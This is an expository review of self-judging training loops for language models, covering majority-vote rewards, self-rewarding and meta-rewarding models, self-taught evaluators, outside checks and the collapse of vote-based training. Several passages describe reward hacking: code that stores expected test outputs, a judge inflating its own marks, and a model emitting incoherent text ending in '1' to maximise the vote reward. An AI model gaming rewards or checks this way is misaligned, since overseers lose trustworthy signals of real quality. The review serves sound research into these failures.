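# External checks in self-judging training loops for language models

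## How self-judging loops work and what counts as an outside check

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, called tokens, and produces an answer by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to solve problems, follow instructions or write working code. This further training needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. People can provide this by writing or marking answers, but their labour is expensive, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable human labels become harder to obtain as models approach expert level in specialised fields.

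One alternative is to take the signal from the model itself, which can grade its own answers, vote among them, or use its own confidence as a score. Training is a self-judged loop if its reward comes only from these grades, votes or confidence scores. In an externally grounded loop, the reward depends on something that the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not determine, such as the result of running a program or the text of a document. In both cases, "base model" means the model before the loop begins, whatever earlier training it had.

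Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* why self-training should help at all, given that it cannot create information the model does not already contain. Their explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model may therefore hold knowledge that rarely appears in its first attempts, and training on its own verdicts can bring that knowledge out. How much there is to bring out, and whether an outside signal can add to it, are empirical questions.

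### One round of the loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks a round of one widely used version of the loop into four steps. The model samples a group of answers to the same problem. A scorer gives each answer a number, in the simplest case 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The training program compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The next round samples from the changed model.

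Suppose the model writes eight solutions to 17 × 24. Three reach the correct answer, 408. Four drop a carry when computing 17 × 4, get 48 instead of 68, and end at 388. The last one makes a mistake in the final addition and gives 308.

The first way to score the solutions is to ask the model itself whether each one is correct. Suppose it accepts two of the three correct solutions and two of the four that end in 388, and rejects the rest.

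Majority voting needs no such prompt. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which a short program extracts the final answer from each solution, finds the most frequent one, and gives a reward of 1 to every solution that agrees with it. The most frequent answer is a pseudo-label, meaning that the model produced it and training treats it as correct. Here the pseudo-label is 388, so those four solutions get the reward and the three correct ones get nothing.

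Exact match compares each final answer with a stored key, 408, and rewards the three correct solutions only.

Any such scorer has a true-positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, and a false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Its discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's index (*J*), is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect scorer has a discrimination of 1. At 0, a scorer's verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below 0, it accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

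| Scoring method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Share correct among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | +0.27 | 50% |
| Majority vote | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | −0.80 | 0% |
| Exact match | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | +1.00 | 100% |

Eight answers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show the mechanism. Rad and colleagues derive that, after the program subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is *J* divided by that standard deviation. In the example, this is about +0.53 for the model's own verdict, −1.6 for the majority vote and +2.07 for exact match. The majority vote therefore pushes the model away from the correct answer, 408, more strongly than the model's own verdicts push it toward 408.

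If one of the four 388s had been 408 instead, the correct answer would have led by four votes to three, and the same voting rule would have scored all eight solutions correctly. The error can also grow as training continues, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. A popular wrong answer earns the reward, so the model produces it more often, which gives it a larger share of the next vote.

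A wrong pseudo-label does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose that two of eight solutions give 388, one gives the correct answer, 408, and the other five give five different wrong numbers. The vote still picks 388, but those five solutions receive 0, as they would have under the true key, so five of the eight rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Although most of the rewards are right, discrimination is still negative, at about −0.29, because the one correct solution receives nothing while two wrong ones receive the reward.

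### From scores to new weights

The later experiments use three training methods. One is supervised fine-tuning on selected answers. The program keeps only the answers that score well and trains the model to reproduce them token by token, much as it would with solutions written by people.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the usual method, DPO, which uses a simple loss function to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, without reinforcement learning.

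*Tulu 3* (2024) gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to training that replaces a learned model of human preferences with an automatic verification function. As in the four steps above, the program samples answers, scores them with that function and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Whether any of these methods is self-judged or externally grounded depends on where its scores come from. Majority-vote training, for example, uses the same reinforcement-learning algorithms as training against an answer key, and only the source of the scores differs.

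The scorer may be a judge, which is a language model that gives a verdict or score on an answer, or a checker, which is a fixed procedure that gives a verdict without a language model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves the word "verifier" for evaluators with guarantees of soundness, which would exclude an ordinary set of program tests. Under the broader definition of a checker given here, a test set qualifies, though it is an imperfect one. A checker is not necessarily an outside check. For example, counting votes takes no language model, but the votes are the model's own outputs. A judge that compares an answer with a retrieved document, however, relies partly on something the weights do not determine.

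### Sharpening and reward hacking

Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that tilts a model towards the answers it already scores highest. In the multiplication example, the model starts by giving 388 half the time and 408 three times in eight. Sharpening by majority vote would drive it towards giving 388 every time. If 408 had been in the lead, the model would have moved towards 408 instead, and a user who asks only once would get the right answer much more often. In both cases, the model gives only answers that it sometimes gave before. He and colleagues derive this behaviour for majority voting and related rewards, assuming that the leading answer stays in the lead. The value of sharpening therefore depends on how often the model's leading answer is right.

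Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training, and calls the pair "hackable" if the proxy ranks one way of behaving above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms of equal value. If the robot earns its reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the second. If it earns equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the two rewards never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders.

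This second case is fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may also choose at random, with any probabilities, a reversal always exists unless the two rewards rank all behaviour alike or one of them is constant. The theorem shows only that a reversal exists, and training may never find it. But a loop that runs for thousands of rounds is a search for whatever raises the score. It may find confident phrasing that the model tends to accept when judging itself, or, when the reward comes from program tests, code that stores the expected outputs and computes nothing.

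### Two meanings of the base model's competence

Claims about whether a loop exceeds "what the base model could already do" are hard to compare because the phrase refers to two different abilities.

One is the ability to produce a correct answer, given enough attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing *n* answers per problem, counting the *c* correct ones, and averaging the following quantity over problems:

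1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* answers contains no correct one. For the multiplication problem, *n* is 8 and *c* is 3, so the estimate is 0.375 for one attempt, 1 − 10/28 = 0.64 for two, and 1 − 5/70 = 0.93 for four. If all eight answers to a second problem are wrong, that problem scores 0 for every *k*. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 is then 0.19, pass@4 is 0.46, and pass@8 is only 0.5.

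A model's reach is the set of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Sharpening can greatly raise pass@1 while leaving reach unchanged, or even shrinking it if the model stops producing rare correct answers.

The other ability is judging. As Chen, Tworek and colleagues observe, pass@k describes the best of *k* samples as picked by an oracle that knows the tests. A model that has to pick for itself may do much worse. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists two separate conditions for self-improvement: the sampled answers must differ in quality ("improvable generation"), and the model's verdicts must track the difference ("informative verification"). The paper's generation-verification gap measures how much a model's answers improve when they are selected using its own verdicts. In the multiplication example, 37.5% of all answers are correct, against 50% of those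 the model accepts, so the gap is 12.5 percentage points.

A loop may escape one of these limits but not the other. If an answer key replaces the model's verdict, the model's poor judgement no longer matters. But if all eight answers are wrong, they all receive 0, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the round. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, an answer that starts with zero probability always stays at zero.

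That result needs two qualifications. Real models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the barrier is the number of samples. A solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts has less than a one in a thousand chance of appearing in eight. The equations also treat each problem separately, so they don't account for Song and colleagues' suggestion that mastering simpler tasks could help with harder ones that need similar skills.

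In the opposite case, a loop could give the model documents or worked examples that let it write answers it could not have written before, but still leave the grading to the model. Training would then keep only the new answers that the model itself judged to be good.

### What each outside signal certifies

An outside check replaces the model's opinion with a fact, and the choice of fact matters. Running a program against tests shows how it behaves on the tested inputs. One problem in Chen, Tworek and colleagues is to sum the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, illustrated with three lists of four or five numbers. If those lists were the whole test set, a program that ignored everything after the fifth number would pass every time, since the tests do not change. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) distinguishes systematic errors like this one, which depend on some property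 of the answer, from random errors. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument, gives a much stronger guarantee, but only about a formal statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Even its strictest procedure, which replays the proof outside the reach of possibly malicious code, assumes that a person has written the intended statement correctly. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of a complicated formula named TheRiemannHypothesis that is not the Riemann hypothesis, so even a flawless proof of the formula would not prove the hypothesis. The risk of proving the wrong statement is greatest when a language model also translates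 the problem into formal language, because, as *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) stresses, the translation can be well formed and provable but still not be what the mathematician wrote.

Simulators and games check an outcome against their own rules. Skalse and colleagues cite a racing game in which a boat circles to pick up bonus items and never follows the course. The game computed the score correctly, but the score was a poor measure of racing. A physical simulator's rules may also not match the world, and simulated runs alone can't show whether they do.

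When the outside check is a document, it can confirm only that a claim matches the text. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes grounding, where a chosen collection of documents supports each claim, from factuality, which is agreement with common knowledge about the world. A grounded answer can therefore be wrong if its source is mistaken. Scientific papers also mix observations with conjectures. *FindLink* (2026), a method for assessing proposed scientific connections, separates the two. It treats a passage proposing a mechanism as evidence that the author proposed it, but not as enough on its own to establish the mechanism.

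A reference answer, a known good answer that the scorer uses for comparison, can verify only part of an answer's quality. For 17 × 24, it can confirm the final number but not the reasoning, and Gupta and Joshi note that a correct result reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. The comparison can also produce a false negative, as when a program that matches strings of characters rejects "0.5" because the key reads "1/2".

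An essay or a piece of medical advice usually can't be graded by matching it to a single string, so the designer may write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a judge score the answer against it. The criteria come from outside the model if a person or a document supplied them, but a language model still decides whether the answer meets them. The score can therefore be wrong because the rubric omits or misstates what matters, or because the judge misapplies a sound criterion.

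## Self-rewarding models and self-taught evaluators

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built the self-judged loop for open-ended work that later studies started from. They argued that a reward model trained on human preferences may hold the language model back, because it stays fixed while the language model improves. A model that judges its own outputs could improve at writing and judging together.

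### One model as writer and judge

Yuan and colleagues began the loop with human data, fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They added 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model wrote the scores and justifications, but the team kept only examples whose scores matched human rankings of the answers.

In each self-judged round, a separate chat model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each. The model in training then marked every answer out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It marked each answer three times, and the answers with the highest and lowest average marks formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The first round used 3,964 such pairs and the second 6,942.

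Yuan and colleagues measured the gains with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 9.94% after training on the human data, 15.38% after one self-judged round and 20.44% after two. They also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the same trend. However, the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. They note that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so some of the gain may be due to length.

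The model also became a better judge, but mostly before the loop began. Without the marking examples, it ranked 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people did. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two self-judged rounds added only three points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell from 60.27% to 57.70% during those rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and expected the improvement to level off. A follow-up, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), addressed the weakness in math by having the model judge solutions step by step.

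### Training the judge as well

Six months after the original paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) proposed that the levelling off occurs because the loop trains the model to write but does not directly train it to judge. To address this, the paper added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares its own judgments.

The experiment used the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' marking examples. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and marked each one 11 times. The program again paired answers by their average marks, but it chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser, which kept answers from growing longer. To train the judge, the program took the answer whose 11 marks varied most, showed the model two judgments of that answer at a time, and asked which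 applied the marking scheme more accurately. The best and worst judgments then formed a separate DPO pair.

Over four rounds, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, rose from 25.47% to 39.44%. The same loop without a meta-judge reached 35.49%, so training the judge accounts for about four of the 14 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts that also uses a GPT-4 judge, the loop scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, but this difference is within the margin of error.

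The meta-judge soon became unreliable. It preferred the judgment with the higher mark in 63% of cases at first, and in 98% after one round of training. The judge learned from these preferences, and its average mark rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five within two rounds. Marks this close to the maximum leave little room to tell good answers from better ones, and they can look like progress if nobody compares them with an outside standard. The team stopped training the judge after the second round and trained only the model's answers in the last two.

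The win rate was lower when an outside judge chose the answer pairs in the first round. It was 24.63% with Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, and 27.85% with the self-judging model. The suspected cause was the reward model's bias toward long answers.

### Labels that come from how the answers are made

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained only the judge, and labelled its training examples without asking it which answer was better. They started with 20,582 instructions that people had written to chatbots. For each one, a separate model, Mixtral, wrote a normal answer. Mixtral then altered the instruction slightly and wrote a good answer to the altered version. This answer should be a poor response to the original instruction, so they labelled it the worse of the two.

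Suppose the instruction is to compute 17 × 24. The altered instruction might be to compute 17 × 26, and a good answer to it ends in 442, which is wrong for the original. The judge sees this answer and an answer to the original instruction in random order, and writes 15 verdicts with reasons. The program keeps one verdict that prefers the answer to the original instruction, or drops the example if there is none. Fine-tuning on the kept verdicts produces the judge for the next round. Mixtral wrote the verdicts in the first round, and the model in training, which began as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote them after that.

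Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, rose from 75.4% to 88.3% in five rounds. Wang and colleagues also ran the procedure with human preference labels instead of the constructed ones, and accuracy peaked at 87.0%. Agreement with human judgments on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, hardly changed.

| System | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
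|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, Llama 2 70B | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 | – | – | – |
| Self-Rewarding with length control, Llama 3 8B | Length-adjusted win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 | – |
| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | Length-adjusted win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 | – |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, Llama 3 70B | Accuracy on RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
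| Self-Taught Evaluator, Llama 3 70B | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

All figures are percentages, and "Start" is the model just before its first round.

The constructed labels are a weak outside signal. The program chooses the winner by which instruction each answer responds to, independently of the judge's weights, and the original instructions came from people. But the labels reflect relevance and are only weak evidence of correctness. If Mixtral miscalculates 17 × 24 as 388, both answers are wrong and the program still labels 388 the winner. If the altered instruction means nearly the same as the original, the "loser" may be just as good.

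The results fit this reading. Accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy on its reasoning questions rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though all the training instructions came from the reasoning category. How Wang and colleagues produced the bad answers also mattered. One round of training brought overall accuracy to 83.8% with altered instructions, but only to 80.7% when they simply asked for a bad answer to the original instruction.

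The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that many self-trained evaluators still use human input, through initial supervised training, human-written prompts, or a human-defined judging format.

### Why self-judged gains should level off

The generation-verification gap of Song and colleagues gives one account of the limit. Its formula is:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

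Here *f* is the model that writes answers, *g* is the judge, and *J* is average quality, for example the share of correct answers. The judge's score for an answer is û_g, and *w* turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". f[w(û_g)] is the model's answers after this reweighting. In a self-judged loop, *f* and *g* are the same model. If training reproduces the reweighted answers exactly, *J* rises by the size of the gap, and it stops rising once the gap is zero.

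Whether the gap shrinks depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes. In the 17 × 24 example, selecting by the model's own verdicts raised the share of correct answers from 37.5% to 50%. If the judge's error rates stayed the same and its mistakes were independent from round to round, the next two rounds would raise that share to 62.5% and 74%, and it would eventually approach 100%. If the model instead accepted the same wrong answers every time, the first round would remove everything it rejects, leaving nothing for the second to remove. Repeated mistakes therefore lead to a plateau, and a model that judges its own work is likely to repeat them.

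Song and colleagues measured something close to the second case. When they trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at least as soon for large models as for small ones. Pass@k rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*, which suggests that the models were losing rare correct answers and settling on wrong ones. On trivia questions there was almost no gap from the start, presumably because a model that does not remember a fact has little basis for checking it.

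Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole course of training with two equations:

dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, where E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b

U_s is the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer, measured as the average negative log-probability, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several. Lower is better for both. *E* is the driving force, which grows with the gap between them, while α, β, *k* and *b* are constants. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, meaning that the solver improves faster than the verifier. The gap then closes, the driving force fades, and the solver's uncertainty approaches a limit exponentially:

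U_s(t) ≈ U_s,∞ + A·e^(−k(α−β)t)

*A* is the distance between the starting point and the limit. If the verifier does not improve (β = 0), the limit is its initial uncertainty plus *b/k*, so the model's initial judging ability determines how well it can eventually write.

The plateau is built into these equations, which Sun and colleagues chose to describe training curves and did not derive from how neural networks learn. As the equations predict, an exponential explained more than 90% of the variation over ten rounds in four settings with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. But uncertainty also falls when a model becomes surer of a wrong answer. This is easy to see in one loop from *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), where the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. An exact fit to that reward squares the old probabilities and rescales them. If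 each final number in the 17 × 24 example counts as one answer, 388 goes from 50% to 62% in a single round and the correct 408 falls from 37.5% to 35%.

Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on the training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions. Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. This raised accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, where both small models had already come within three points of DeepSeek-V3, the replacement raised one model's accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered the other's by 0.8. Outside answers helped where they were clearly better than the model's own, and the round in which they were introduced made little difference.

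### Whether models judge better than they write

Both theories depend on a model selecting answers better than it produces them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this on 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4-turbo. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then chose the best. The researchers compared its choice with an answer drawn at random from the same set. Across mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction-following, the chosen answers were not statistically significantly better in 54 of 56 comparisons. On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B Chat's choices were correct 36.6% of the time, against 42.5% for random picks.

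This result is compatible with a small advantage. The strongest models in the study had small positive differences on nearly every task, and GPT-4-turbo had little room to gain on GSM8K because it already answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues also point out that self-rewarding loops set an easier task, since the model only has to put a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one in the right order. They still suspect that weak judging explains why returns diminished in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

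More recent models benefit more clearly from judging their own answers, but they still miss many of the correct ones. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested models on 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers and therefore easy to check. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer among eight samples on 54.7% of the problems, but selected a correct one on only 41.9%. Jain calculates that it recovered 36% of the possible gain from sampling, which implies an accuracy of about 35% for a single attempt. The model's selection therefore raised accuracy by roughly seven percentage points, and perfect selection would have added another 13. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of the possible gain.

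Jain also reports that a stronger model from another family improved the selection by 3.5 points, or three of the 86 problems, and that a weaker one worsened it by 2.3 points, or two problems. These results are tentative, as is the claim that the shortfall widens with ability, which rests on two model families. Jain calls the shortfall a structural ceiling on self-improvement, but the experiment involved only selection, not training.

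A model that puts more effort into judging can sometimes find a correct answer that a majority vote would miss. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to one AIME problem. Only one was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong answer. When the model checked the candidates, it gave the correct one a score of 0.98 and ranked it first. This is a single problem, but it shows that a model's judgments can contain information that its most frequent answer lacks.

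### Recent gains with little outside signal

Several newer systems reportedly improve despite these limits. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces marks out of five with comparisons. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair several times, in both orders. An answer's reward is its share of wins, adjusted for length. A verdict earns a reward if it agrees with the overall ranking. The prompts are the only outside input to either reward.

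After a few dozen training steps, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%, with almost no change in answer length. GPT-4o also compared the trained model's writing with the original model's and preferred the trained model's in 62.83% of comparisons for summaries and 61.50% for stories. All the final scores therefore came from language models. GPT-4 Turbo gave similar verdicts on the summaries, so those results are less likely to reflect a quirk of GPT-4o, but the two OpenAI models may share preferences.

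Ou and colleagues also reran the older methods on Qwen3-8B without their human training data. Meta-Rewarding reached 54.73%, while Self-Rewarding ended at 51.29%, slightly below the untrained model. This suggests that the human examples accounted for much of the improvement in the original experiment. Removing the reward for consistent verdicts lowered SERL's result to 54.50%, so training the judge helped here too. But this reward also favors a judge that makes the same mistake every time. A similar reward for self-agreement caused the collapse of majority-vote training, and SERL's 48 training steps are too few to show whether it would also collapse.

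A crude outside signal can be worse for training than a capable model's own judgments. In one of the study's comparisons, a model trained to match the wording of human reference summaries lost almost every contest with SERL. Its summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's, and word overlap is a crude measure of a summary's quality.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, did without verdicts altogether. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. Another, the Generator, answers the question first without the hint and then with it. The Proposer's reward, apart from penalties for long hints and repeated questions, is

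δ = average over tokens of [log p(token | question) − log p(token | question, hint)]

where the tokens are those of the unaided answer, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A large δ means that the hint makes the Generator much less likely to write what it wrote on its own. DPO then trains the Generator to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. To keep training stable, the program uses only the pairs in the lower half of the range of δ.

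The reported gains include 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark designed for a language-model judge, and 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME, which is scored against an answer key. The AIME gain is harder to dismiss as a change of style. But δ measures how far a hint changes the answer, and a misleading hint can change it as much as a good one, so the paper's theoretical guarantee depends on how often the hinted answer is worse than the unhinted one.

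*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run of improvement. A Challenger writes hard tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge rewards both. The Judge trains on pairs of answers whose ranking is known in advance, much as in the Self-Taught Evaluator. In some pairs, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well. In others, an answer that combines solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

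J-Zero beat its baselines by an average of 4.2 points on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and by 8.0 points on three without them. The first figure is more reliable, because quality on the other three benchmarks is a matter of preference. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while rival methods, including G-Zero, declined after two. Chu and colleagues attribute this mainly to updating the Judge, because a frozen Judge gave weaker results.

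The "zero data" in the paper's title refers to the tasks, which the system writes itself. The Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that another team had already trained to score answers. J-Zero therefore has an outside source of judgment from the first round, so its ten rounds of progress are not evidence that a model can keep improving using only its own judgments.

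## Majority-vote training compared with training on true answers

The self-rewarding experiments mostly used language models to score the final results, and often changed the data and the judge at the same time. Mathematics problems with known answers allow a cleaner test, in which two copies of a model train on the same problems with the same algorithm. One copy is rewarded for matching the true answer and the other for matching the most frequent answer among its own solutions, so any consistent difference between them comes from the reward.

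### Early parity, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They call the majority-vote version Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). In each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a program rewarded the solutions that gave the most frequent final answer. They trained separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME papers, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. They tested every run on held-out problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

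SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the base model's on all three training sets. On MATH and the AIME papers, this matched training on true answers. On DAPO, accuracy rose at a similar rate in both runs at first, but SRT peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the accuracy that the true-answer run eventually reached. SRT's accuracy then fell, while the true-answer run kept improving slowly.

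As accuracy fell, SRT's reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base model. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and a final answer of "1". This strategy maximizes the majority-vote reward because when all 32 solutions end in "1", they all match the majority answer and earn the full reward, whatever the question.

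Training on the easier problems in MATH also collapsed, but later, when it went beyond two passes through the data. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed on DAPO too, so the failure was not limited to one model.

### Five rewards and their failures

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. Again, majority-vote training matched or beat true-answer training early on, and its reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall. They also tested four rewards that measure the model's confidence without counting votes.

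| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most frequent answer | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Very short solutions |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
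| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token solution has a probability of 0.59 and a ten-token solution has a probability of 0.35. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty, but repeated phrases are easy to predict, so repetition raises the average.

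He and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by varying how randomly the model sampled, how many solutions it wrote per problem, how many updates it made per batch, and whether it was penalized for moving away from the base model. Performance still declined under nearly every setting. The penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Majority-vote training collapsed sooner when more solutions were included in the vote. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the answer the model gives most often more reliably, but doesn't make that answer correct. Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse to around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

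In a further experiment, the team trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each, and tracked the solution it wrote when it always chose the most probable next token. On 22 problems, this solution stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only raised the model's confidence in it. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, so the result is only indirect evidence about majority voting.

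### How each update changes the odds

He and colleagues explain the growing certainty with a short derivation. It starts from a standard objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it stands before the update. For a fixed reward *r*, the best new distribution multiplies the old probability of each solution by e^(r/β) and then rescales everything to sum to 1. With majority voting, *r* is 1 for solutions that reach the leading answer and 0 for all others. If the leading answer has a share *p* of the probability, its new share is

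p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The share of all other answers is (1 − p) over the same denominator. Dividing one by the other gives

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each ideal update therefore multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β).

With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. Suppose the leading answer starts with a 40% share, which is odds of 0.67. One update raises the odds to 1.81, a 64% share, and a second raises them to 4.93, an 83% share. If the leading answer is right, accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 83%. If it is wrong, its share grows just as much, because the formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. A correct answer that started with a 30% share would then fall to 18% after one update and 8% after two.

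He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's share approaches 1 as the updates continue. With ideal updates, the combined share of all the other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each time, which is 0.37 in the example. They assume that the leading answer never changes and, because a real training step goes only part of the ideal distance, that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of it. They checked both assumptions on four problems, sampling 1,024 solutions at every step. The leading answers did not change, and their shares rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% in 50 steps.

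The penalty's effect also depends on which model it is measured from. The proof measures KL divergence from the current model, which changes with every update, so the gains compound. A penalty measured from the base model would hold the ideal share in the example at 0.64 however long training went on. But such a penalty limits the share only when β is large. The main runs by He and colleagues had no such penalty, and the one they tested used β = 0.005, which makes the factor e^200. Even a penalty measured from the base model would then leave almost all the probability on the leading answer, which may be one reason the penalty helped so little.

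If the leading answer never changed on any problem, a fully trained model would be as accurate as the base model's majority vote. Accuracy would plateau there, which is not what happened on DAPO. "1" can't have been the leading answer to most problems at the start, so the leading answer must have changed during training. The theorem explains how a wrong answer becomes more common on one problem, but not how the same answer comes to dominate all of them.

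### How one answer takes over

Wrong labels partly explain why majority-vote training deteriorates. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on true answers, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones masked. Training with the wrong labels masked stayed stable, while training with all the majority-vote labels brought a brief improvement and then rapid deterioration. The labels had been growing less accurate for some time before the sharp drop. Label accuracy shows a similar fall in R-Zero, a system that writes its own problems and labels them by vote. Masking the wrong labels requires knowing the true answers, so it cannot fix the problem when those answers are unavailable.

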